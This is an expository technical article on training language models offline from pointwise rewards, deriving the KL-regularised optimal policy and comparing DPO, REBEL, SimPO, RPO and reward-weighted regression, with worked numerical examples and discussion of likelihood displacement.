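# Training language models offline from pointwise rewards

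## The training objective and its exact solution

Offline training from pointwise rewards is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training. A developer starts with a fixed set of prompts and numerically scored responses, and trains the model to give high-scoring responses more probability and low-scoring responses less. The model generates no new responses during training, whereas in online reinforcement learning it keeps generating new ones to be scored. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe reinforcement learning as the computationally dominant way of training models to reason after pre-training.

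Most of the offline methods start from the same objective as the online ones. Its exact solution is a formula for the ideal model, but the formula contains a number that nobody can compute directly. The methods differ mainly in how they handle that number.

### Prompts, responses and scores

A prompt x is the text given to a language model, and a response y is the complete text the model produces. For any prompt, the model assigns every possible response a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes). A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. Training starts from a frozen copy called the reference policy, π_ref. This is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which it learns to imitate example responses.

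The score R(x,y) often comes from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It can also come from a program that checks a mathematical answer against the known one, or runs code against unit tests and returns the fraction passed. A score from a program is usually called a verifiable reward. Users also supply scores when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All of these are pointwise rewards because each applies to a single response.

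A pairwise preference records only which of two responses to a prompt is better. If two programs for one problem pass 10% and 20% of their tests, and two programs for another problem pass 90% and 100%, the preferences are the same even though the scores are very different. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that, as a result, training on a pair can make one of the responses less likely even when both are better than what the model currently writes. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparisons usually have to come from paid raters, while ordinary users leave single ratings in much larger numbers, and that comparing two strong responses gets harder as models improve.

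This contrast is not clean, because many reward models are themselves trained on pairs. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 5 to every score for one prompt fits the comparisons equally well, and a score of 2 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as a score of 2 on another. Some newer reward models avoid this problem by training on absolute ratings, and test-suite pass rates don't have it. The exact solution below does not depend on such offsets.

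### Where the responses come from

The scored responses used in training can come from three kinds of source, and the choice strongly affects the results of later experiments. Offline data come from an outside source, such as human writers or a stronger model. The reference policy generates off-policy data before training begins. The policy being trained generates online data during training, so these data change as the policy does.

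Others use these terms differently. "Offline training" commonly means training on any fixed set of responses, whether they are offline or off-policy in the narrow sense. Engineers who build online systems call a response off-policy as soon as the model has been updated since generating it. The narrow distinction matters because responses that are off-policy in the narrow sense are, by construction, ones the reference policy tends to write, while a stronger model's responses may be ones the reference policy would almost never write.

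### The objective

For each prompt, training aims to maximise

J(π) = E_π[R(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

and then averages over prompts. The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The positive number β sets the price of a nat in units of reward, so a small β lets the policy move further.

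Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response to each prompt, or spreads it over several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They list reports of lost fluency and diversity from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text. This second reason has less force when a program checks the answer.

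### Deriving the optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in full, and it takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over responses from π, both terms fit inside one average:

J(π) = E_π[ R(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now take out a factor of −β, and write R(x,y)/β as the logarithm of its own exponential so that it can join the other logarithm:

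J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not add up to one. They add up to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)

which is the normalising constant (papers usually call it the partition function). Dividing the denominator by Z(x) turns it into a proper distribution,

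π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the division leaves behind a term β log Z(x), which does not depend on π. So

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The objective therefore reaches its maximum, β log Z(x), when π = π*. This holds for any reward function, provided Z(x) is finite and π can be any distribution. A real network may only approximate π*.

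Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They argue that the recipe works because it approaches this target distribution, and that its success owes little to reward maximisation as such. Without the penalty, maximising reward makes the policy collapse, while other ways of minimising a divergence to a target work well without reinforcement learning. They concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities, including an earlier finding that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Offline methods need only the more modest point that there is a definite target, which one can try to fit directly.

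Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the equation on which most of the methods rest:

R(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The left-hand side is the calibrated target, which is the reward minus a prompt-specific constant. The right-hand side is β times the log-ratio, the logarithm of the response's probability under the optimal policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The equation holds for each response separately, regardless of where the response came from, so a developer can use it with a fixed dataset. Fitting the equation to the responses in a dataset constrains the policy at those responses but doesn't determine how it distributes the remaining probability.

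### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and let β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward R | π_ref × exp(R) | π* | Calibrated target R − log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.085 | −1.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.314 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 2.009 | 0.427 | 1.45 |

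The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 4.70, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives π*. Average reward rises from 1.00 under the reference policy to 2.08 under π*, with a KL penalty of 0.54 nats, so the objective is about 1.55, which equals log Z, as derived. The reference policy has no penalty, so its objective is 1.00. A policy that always answers D earns the full reward of 3 but has a penalty of 2.30 nats, so its objective is 0.70, lower than the reference policy's.

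C and D gain probability, while A and B lose it. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z ≈ 1.55, the point where the calibrated target changes sign. This threshold is above the reference policy's average reward whenever rewards differ, so a response must beat the average by some margin to gain probability. B's reward is exactly average, and B loses over 40% of its probability. Matrenok and colleagues note that the threshold also equals the optimal policy's average reward minus the KL penalty.

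Lowering β raises the threshold. At β = 0.5 the threshold is 1.99, C's probability rises only slightly from its reference value (0.200 to 0.203), and D's is 0.749. At β = 0.25 the threshold is 2.43, D has 96% of the probability, and C falls below its reference value. Rewards and β affect the optimal policy only through the ratio R/β, so multiplying both by ten leaves the policy unchanged. Repeating the training has the same effect as lowering β. Two rounds at β = 1, with the first round's optimal policy as the second round's reference, produce the same optimal policy as one round at β = 0.5.

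Adding 10 to all four rewards multiplies Z by exp(10) and so raises log Z by 10, which leaves every calibrated target, and hence π*, unchanged. The arbitrary offsets of a Bradley–Terry reward model therefore don't matter in principle, though they hurt a method that uses the raw score and gets Z(x) wrong.

### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Z is a sum of four terms in the example, but for a real model it has a term for every finite string of tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 tokens, and each term requires a probability from the reference policy and a score from the reward function. Keeping only the most probable responses isn't safe either. In the example, D has a tenth of the reference probability but supplies 43% of Z, and 96% at β = 0.25. Rare, high-scoring responses dominate the sum when β is small, which also makes estimates of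 Z from samples noisy.

Z(x) is the only unknown in the equation. The dataset already contains the reward for each response, and the policy and the reference policy can each compute the response's probability in a single parallel pass over the text, without generating anything. Setting log Z to zero would not work, because in the example it would make the target probabilities 0.400, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009, which no distribution can satisfy.

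### How online methods avoid it, and what they pay

Online methods don't need Z(x), because they can improve the policy step by step without knowing where the maximum of J is. They repeat a loop in which the current policy generates responses, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another network, the critic, predicts the expected reward from a partial response. The update depends on the advantage, which is how far the outcome exceeded that prediction. A standard PPO setup runs four large models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's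 standard deviation. A group containing A, B, C and D once each would get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective, whereas PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward.

Generation is the most time-consuming part of training. A model produces tokens one after another, a batch may have to wait for its longest response, and the policy must generate again after each update. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect earlier measurements in which generation takes roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. Their own figures are lower, at 49% on a workload with shorter responses and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. *SortedRL*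 (2026) reports that a single round of generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Some of the generated responses provide no learning signal, because when all responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero.

Training on fixed responses removes generation from the training loop, because the responses are generated once, before training starts. If generation takes 70% of a step, removing it makes each step a little over three times faster. But Gholipour and colleagues insist on comparing methods by the resources they need to reach a given quality, so faster steps do not guarantee a threefold saving, and a method that never reaches that quality saves nothing.

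### Ways of dealing with Z(x)

An offline method that fits π* has to deal with the constant β log Z(x). Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt cancels it. For example, the rewards of D and A differ by 3, and so do their calibrated targets, 1.45 and −1.55. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this cancellation, so it needs pairs. Weighted training works with single responses. It imitates each response from the reference policy in proportion to exp(R/β), which makes Z(x) a common factor in the weights for a prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, does not try to find a separate Z(x) for each prompt, which Richemond and colleagues criticise as a strong simplification. Their own method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to predict β log Z(x) from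 the prompt, and related methods estimate it from sampled responses. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) keeps the equation but replaces the reward with one for which Z(x) is known before training begins.

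## Using pairs of responses: DPO and REBEL

Take two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂. The exact solution gives one equation for each, and both equations contain the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other leaves

R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂) = β [ log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ]

The only unknown left is π*, which training replaces with the model π. The bracket then becomes the log-ratio of y₁ minus the log-ratio of y₂, written Δ. DPO and REBEL both fit βΔ to the difference in reward. DPO uses only the sign of that difference, while REBEL also uses its size.

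### DPO: fitting the order

Rafailov and colleagues started from human comparisons, with no scores at all. The Bradley–Terry probability that raters prefer response y_w to response y_l, σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)), contains only a difference of rewards, so βΔ can take the place of that difference, with y_w as y₁ and y_l as y₂. The model then implies a probability of σ(βΔ) for each recorded preference, and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

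L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ)

This is an ordinary classification loss, and minimising it requires neither a separate reward model nor any generation. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so Δ is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each gradient step moves the parameters along

β σ(−βΔ) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

which pushes the preferred response up and the other down with equal weight. The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at one half and shrinks as the model separates the pair correctly. At βΔ = 3 it is 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left this factor out.

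The derivation assumes that labels come from raters who sometimes disagree. For the four responses A to D, with rewards 0 to 3 and β = 1, 73% of raters prefer D to C under Bradley–Terry. With labels in that proportion, the loss is lowest at Δ = 1, the correct value for π*. But a developer who already has scores will usually mark the higher-scoring response as preferred. With only that label, the loss has no minimum at any finite Δ, because increasing Δ always lowers it. IPO, a variant of DPO, sets a finite target instead. Labeling by the higher score also gives a pair with rewards 0 and 3 the same label as a pair with rewards 0 and 1.

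### REBEL: fitting the size of the difference

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, regress one side of the subtracted equation on the other:

L_REBEL = ( βΔ − [R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)] )²

This loss has a finite minimum and doesn't depend on the order of the two responses. If it were zero for every possible pair of responses to a prompt, every log-ratio would equal R/β plus a shared constant. Probabilities must sum to one, so that constant could only be −log Z(x), and the policy would be exactly π*. No dataset comes close to covering every pair, and the guarantee that Gao and colleagues prove is correspondingly weaker. If the model predicts reward differences well on average over the training distribution, it performs nearly as well as any policy which that distribution covers. The bound gets worse as the policy used for comparison puts more probability on responses that are rare in the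 training distribution.

The published version of REBEL is iterative. In each round, the current policy generates new pairs and then serves as the reference for the next update. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the first round already fits the optimal policy relative to π_ref, and they use that round alone as an offline method.

Two comparisons by Gao and colleagues bear on whether the size of the reward difference helps. They trained models online to summarise Reddit posts, using either REBEL or an iterative version of DPO. The data for DPO was collected in the same way as REBEL's, but with the reward differences reduced to better-or-worse labels. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 55.1% of the time, compared with 47.2% for DPO's. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%.

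For the offline comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, and both methods trained on the best and worst of the five. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, one round of REBEL had a length-corrected win rate of 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO. The uncorrected rates were almost the same (41.8% and 41.6%), as were the scores on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions (34.5 and 34.0). REBEL's offline advantage is therefore small. Pairing the best response with the worst probably makes most reward gaps large, so using their exact size would help less.

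### SimPO: dropping the reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keep the pairs and the classification loss but define the implicit reward as β times the average log-probability per token. With |y| for the length of a response in tokens, the loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred response's implicit reward should exceed the other's. SimPO removes π_ref because it plays no part when the model generates text. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. When the log-probability was not divided by length, the model drifted towards longer and worse responses. SimPO recommends β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, and reports gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

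SimPO has no KL penalty, so it does not fit π*, and its β is not a penalty per nat of KL divergence. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting point, and they measured a low KL divergence from it.

### A family containing several of these losses

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a general loss, RPO, as a distance between βΔ and η[R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)], where η rescales the rewards. With a squared distance and two responses, this is REBEL's loss up to a constant factor. The paper's other distance converts both numbers into preference probabilities with σ and takes the KL divergence between them, which amounts to DPO with fractional labels. DPO itself is the case where the target difference is infinite. SimPO fits only loosely, because the reference policy it would imply isn't a valid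 probability distribution.

Both distances are zero at the same Δ, but they penalise errors differently. Suppose βΔ is 3 below its target. The squared distance, with the factor of ½ that Sun and colleagues use, is 4.5 whatever the target. The KL distance is about 1.0 if the target is 1, but only 0.005 if the target is 8, because σ(5) and σ(8) are both nearly one.

Their experiments treat the scores of a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth, so the evaluation measures the same quantity that each method optimises. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled several responses to each of 120,000 user prompts, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random one. The table gives the share of 1,024 test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model above its starting point.

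| Offline method, two responses per prompt | Use of the reward | 8B win rate (%) | 70B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | order | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | order | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| RPO, KL distance | size of difference | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO, squared distance | size of difference | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| KTO | good or bad label | 65.8 | 68.9 |

The 8B figures average three runs, with 95% intervals of one to three points, and each 70B figure comes from one run. Keeping the size of the reward difference didn't help here, and REBEL's squared loss did clearly worse than DPO. This conflicts with what Gao and colleagues found. The data don't obviously explain the conflict, since pairing the best response with a random one should produce gaps of varied size, which is when size is most useful. The weighting may be the cause. At the start of training, the squared loss gives each pair a gradient proportional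 to its reward difference, so a minority of pairs with wide gaps can dominate, whereas DPO starts by weighting all pairs equally.

Sun and colleagues also found that four responses per prompt were no better than two. With four responses, online training with the KL distance raised the win rate from 70.2% to 78.6% for the 8B model and from 77.1% to 85.7% for the 70B model. That advantage depended on access to the true judge. When the online runs used a reward model trained on the preference pairs, their win rates were only 57.3% and 52.9%, and the learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell. These results are all for chat, and Sun and colleagues call for similar tests on mathematics and code.

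### What a pair leaves out

Suppose the dataset holds two pairs for the example prompt, A with B (rewards 0 and 1) and C with D (rewards 2 and 3). DPO receives the same label for each pair, and REBEL receives the same target, a difference of 1. Yet π* lowers the probabilities of A and B and raises those of C and D. The last column below shows a different policy that also has a REBEL loss of exactly zero.

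| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* | Another zero-loss policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.400 | 0.085 | 0.230 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.470 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.314 | 0.127 |
| D | 3 | 0.100 | 0.427 | 0.173 |

The other policy makes B more likely and C less likely, the reverse of what π* does, and its average reward is 1.24 instead of 2.08. The loss constrains how probability divides within each pair, but not how much each pair gets in total. Adding B and C as a third pair would link the first two, and zero loss would then imply π = π*. Prompts commonly have only one pair, so this link is missing. A pointwise target, by contrast, fixes the probability of each response. The calibrated targets of A and B are −1.55 and −0.55, which set their probabilities at 0.085 and 0.173 and leave 0.741 for everything else.

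The argument for using pairs is that they don't require a common reward scale across prompts. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels this offset, so pairing loses no real information in this case. DPO needs only the order of the two scores, so it can be used with a judge that spreads its scores widely on some prompts and narrowly on others. REBEL, however, does need the spread to be consistent across prompts, because doubling every reward for one prompt has the same effect as halving β for that prompt.

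This is a good answer for raw scores, but pairing discards the level of the rewards relative to β log Z(x), which depends on how well the reference policy usually does on the prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises β log Z(x) by the same amount, so the relative level doesn't change. It is therefore as well defined for a Bradley–Terry reward model as for a test suite, and pairing discards it in both cases.

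### Likelihood displacement

In practice, the undetermined level of the log-probabilities often drifts down during training, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the preference loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair.

*C2-DPO* (2025) explains why the DPO loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall. Each pair has two unknown probabilities, but zero loss imposes only one equation on them, so both can rise or both can fall. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) adds that the weight on a DPO update approaches zero once the gap between the two responses is wide, so later updates no longer push the preferred response's probability back up.

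Razin and colleagues explain the direction of the drift geometrically. A language model scores each candidate next token by the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector. Training on a preference for one token over another pushes the hidden vector along the difference between the two token vectors. This raises the score of every token whose vector points that way, whether or not the token appears in the data. If the two tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token. The analysis assumes that training can adjust hidden vectors freely, which isn't true of real models, so the explanation also relies on the experiments.

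The simplest experiment used one prompt and single-token responses. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. Such drops do not require any of the causes that earlier work had proposed, which were limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets and the initial fine-tuning. The drops occurred with one prompt and one token, and also in base models without fine-tuning.

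For longer responses, the theory gives a similarity score for each pair. Summing the hidden vectors over each response gives two vectors, and the score is their inner product minus the squared length of the preferred response's vector. On two public preference datasets, training on subsets of 512 pairs with high scores made the probability of the preferred responses fall sharply, while training on subsets with low scores made it rise. Overlap in wording was not a useful predictor. The theory covers a broad class of losses that depend only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Razin and colleagues list REBEL among these, though their experiments used DPO and IPO.

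They also showed that the damage can be serious by using DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model generated pairs of responses, and refusals were marked as preferred. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, the kind of similar pair that causes trouble. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

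Dataset size also matters. According to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), training on few prompts makes the preferred responses more likely and the others less likely. With many prompts, both may become less likely, and the responses that become more likely instead may be good or bad.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a more formal account in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss follows not only from the sound objective but also from a flawed one, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset, so moving probability to any other response incurs no penalty. If some response outside the data scores at least as well as those in it, the optimum of the flawed objective cuts every response in the data to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. The proof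 doesn't show that training reaches this optimum.

However, a drop in the preferred response's probability is not always a fault. In the four-response example, π* itself lowers the probability of B, the better response in its pair, from 0.300 to 0.173. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add that a few outlying tokens account for much of the drop. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, while the lowest in each response was typically around −10. The problem is still open, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods of this kind.

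The proposed remedies differ in whether they discard data. Razin and colleagues prevented the loss of refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so the method had to discard at least 85% of the data in this setting. Adding an ordinary imitation term on the preferred responses also stopped refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, and reports better results from a training schedule that keeps them than from two methods that add terms to the DPO loss.

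Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the missing Z(x) and penalise any change in the pair's combined probability, which they normalise for length. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%. The penalty stops the drift, but it holds the pair's total at the reference policy's value, which is generally not optimal. In the example, the combined probability of A and B should fall from 0.70 to 0.26, and that of C and D should rise from 0.30 to 0.74. Whether a pair's total should rise or fall depends on how its rewards compare with β log Z(x), which the subtraction removed.

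## Weighting or filtering training examples by reward

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every response in a dataset equally. The methods in this section use the same kind of training but weight each response according to its reward. They don't need pairs of responses, and their weights are never negative.

### Deriving the weights

Since J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), online training in effect minimises KL(π‖π*), which is an average over responses from π. Reward-weighted regression minimises the divergence in the other direction:

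KL(π*‖π) = E_π*[log π*(y|x)] − E_π*[log π(y|x)]

This is also zero only when π = π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the task is to maximise the average log-probability of responses sampled from π*. Nobody can sample from π* directly, but responses from the reference policy will do if each carries the weight π*/π_ref, which the exact solution supplies:

E_π*[log π(y|x)] = E_π_ref[w(x,y) log π(y|x)], with w(x,y) = exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

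The result is the usual maximum-likelihood loss with a weight on each response. For the four responses A to D at β = 1, the weights are 0.21, 0.58, 1.57 and 4.27.

Minimising either direction of the KL divergence leads to the same policy if the network can represent π*. If it can't, KL(π*‖π) heavily penalises a policy for giving little probability to any response that is likely under π*, so weighted training tends to spread probability widely, including over some mediocre responses.

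Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, introduced the method to learn motor commands that move a robot arm's hand along a desired path. Their derivation has no reference policy and no KL penalty. They use an exponential transformation to make the rewards positive, then alternate between two steps. The first divides each sample's transformed reward by the total over all samples, and the second fits the policy to the samples with those weights. The algorithm re-estimates the transformation's scale, which corresponds to 1/β, in every round. On a one-dimensional test problem, this adaptation made learning about four times faster. After two hours of training, a simulated arm with three joints produced commands almost identical to the analytical optimum.

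### When some prompts have higher rewards than others

Leaving out Z(x) and weighting by exp(R/β) alone makes each prompt's total weight proportional to Z(x). A network that could fit each prompt separately would still learn π*, because Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt and omitting it doesn't change their relative weights. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts and trains on only a few responses to each, so a prompt's total weight determines its influence.

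If two prompts have the same four responses, but every reward is 3 higher for the second prompt, the optimal policy is the same for both. At β = 1, though, the second prompt's unnormalised weights are e³, or about 20, times larger, so it receives 95% of the total weight. At β = 0.5, they are about 400 times larger. This difference between prompts is arbitrary when the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Rewards from a test suite have a meaningful scale, but the reference policy often already handles high-reward prompts well, so training concentrates on the prompts with the least left to learn.

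Normalising the weights within each prompt removes the imbalance. The developer collects several responses to a prompt and divides each exp(R/β) by the sum for that group. Every prompt then has a total weight of one, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the weights. This doesn't work with one response per prompt, because its weight is always one regardless of its reward. With only a few responses, the group's sum is a noisy estimate, and a mediocre response can get most of the weight because the others happen to be worse.

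When each prompt has only one response, a second network can help by predicting the prompt's average reward, V. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains such a network and uses weights of exp((R − V)/β). Subtracting V removes differences in average reward between prompts, but not differences in spread. If a prompt's rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the remaining normalising constant is exp(σ²/(2β²)), so at σ/β = 2 the prompt counts about seven times as much as one whose rewards hardly vary. The paper's derivation keeps the normalising constant until the last step and then drops it.

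Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, where the old reward-weighted regression did badly. On a task with a four-legged walker, the advantage-weighted version reached an average return of 5,067, compared with 181 for the original. Part of the gap comes from the new version's reuse of data from earlier rounds, but removing only the baseline V noticeably reduced performance. They capped the weights at 20 to stop a few samples from producing huge gradients. With their β of 0.05, a reward just 0.15 above the baseline reaches the cap, so unless their code rescaled the rewards, the method must have behaved much like a filter. The method also learned from fixed datasets of a million steps, producing policies that matched or beat the ones that generated the data.

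### Responses from another source

The weights above assume that the responses were sampled from the reference policy. If they come from a different distribution μ, weighting by exp(R/β) fits a policy proportional to μ(y|x) exp(R/β), which is optimal for a KL penalty that measures distance from μ instead of π_ref. For example, a dataset containing A, B, C and D once each leads to probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, whereas π* has 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43. Raising β then moves the model toward μ instead of π_ref, because the weights become nearly equal when β is very large.

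The correction is to multiply each weight by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x). In the example these ratios are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and multiplying by them restores π*. The correction is rarely practical for real text. Nobody knows the probability that a human writer would produce a given response, and even when the source is another model, the ratio is a product of per-token ratios. If the reference policy gives each token 10% less probability than the source does, the ratio for a 500-token response is about 10⁻²³. Small differences in that percentage between responses change their weights by orders of magnitude.

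Peters and Schaal recommend this kind of correction when training an initial policy offline, while Peng and colleagues accept the data distribution as the reference. Methods that fit the log-ratio equation don't need the correction.

### Filtering as a special case

Filtering gives a weight of one to responses that score above a threshold and zero to the rest. If the reference policy generated the responses, the fitted policy is the reference policy restricted to the responses that pass, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Keeping C and D in the example gives them probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, for an average reward of 2.33 and a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. The optimal policy with the same KL divergence (β ≈ 0.58) has an average reward of 2.59, because it also raises the probability of D relative to C.

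When the reward is either 0 or 1, reward-weighted regression becomes filtering as β approaches zero. A correct answer has exp(1/β) times the weight of an incorrect one, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. In the limit, the model keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct answers and gives incorrect ones zero probability.

Using the same reward threshold for every prompt creates the same imbalance as omitting Z(x). A prompt that the reference policy answers correctly 90% of the time contributes nine times as many examples as one it answers correctly 10% of the time. Keeping a fixed number of responses per prompt avoids this imbalance. Keeping only the best of N responses trains the model to imitate best-of-N sampling.

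Many self-training methods repeatedly generate responses, filter them and fine-tune on those that remain. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places STaR, ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) and ReST-EM in this group, and attributes their stability to the lack of negative examples, which keeps the objective bounded above. *Agent Q* (2024), which trains AI agents, notes that such methods limit divergence from the starting model only indirectly, through the number of training rounds. It reports that they tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning, and that its own experiments largely agree.

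### The effective size of the sample

Unequal weights reduce a dataset's effective size, usually measured as the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with about the same precision. As a fraction of the actual sample size, this is E[w]²/E[w²], where w is an example's weight and the expectations are over responses from the reference policy.

Suppose the rewards for a prompt are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then

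E[exp(R/β)] = exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²)) and E[exp(2R/β)] = exp(2m/β + 2σ²/β²)

If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each example is weighted by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, the effective share of examples is exp(−σ²/β²). This share is the squared mean weight divided by the mean squared weight, and it doesn't depend on the mean reward. The optimal policy's average reward is σ²/β higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is σ²/(2β²).

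| σ/β | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Effective share | Effective examples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2σ | 0.02 | 96% | 9,608 |
| 0.5 | 0.5σ | 0.125 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 1 | 1σ | 0.5 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2 | 2σ | 2.0 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 3σ | 4.5 | 0.012% | 1 |

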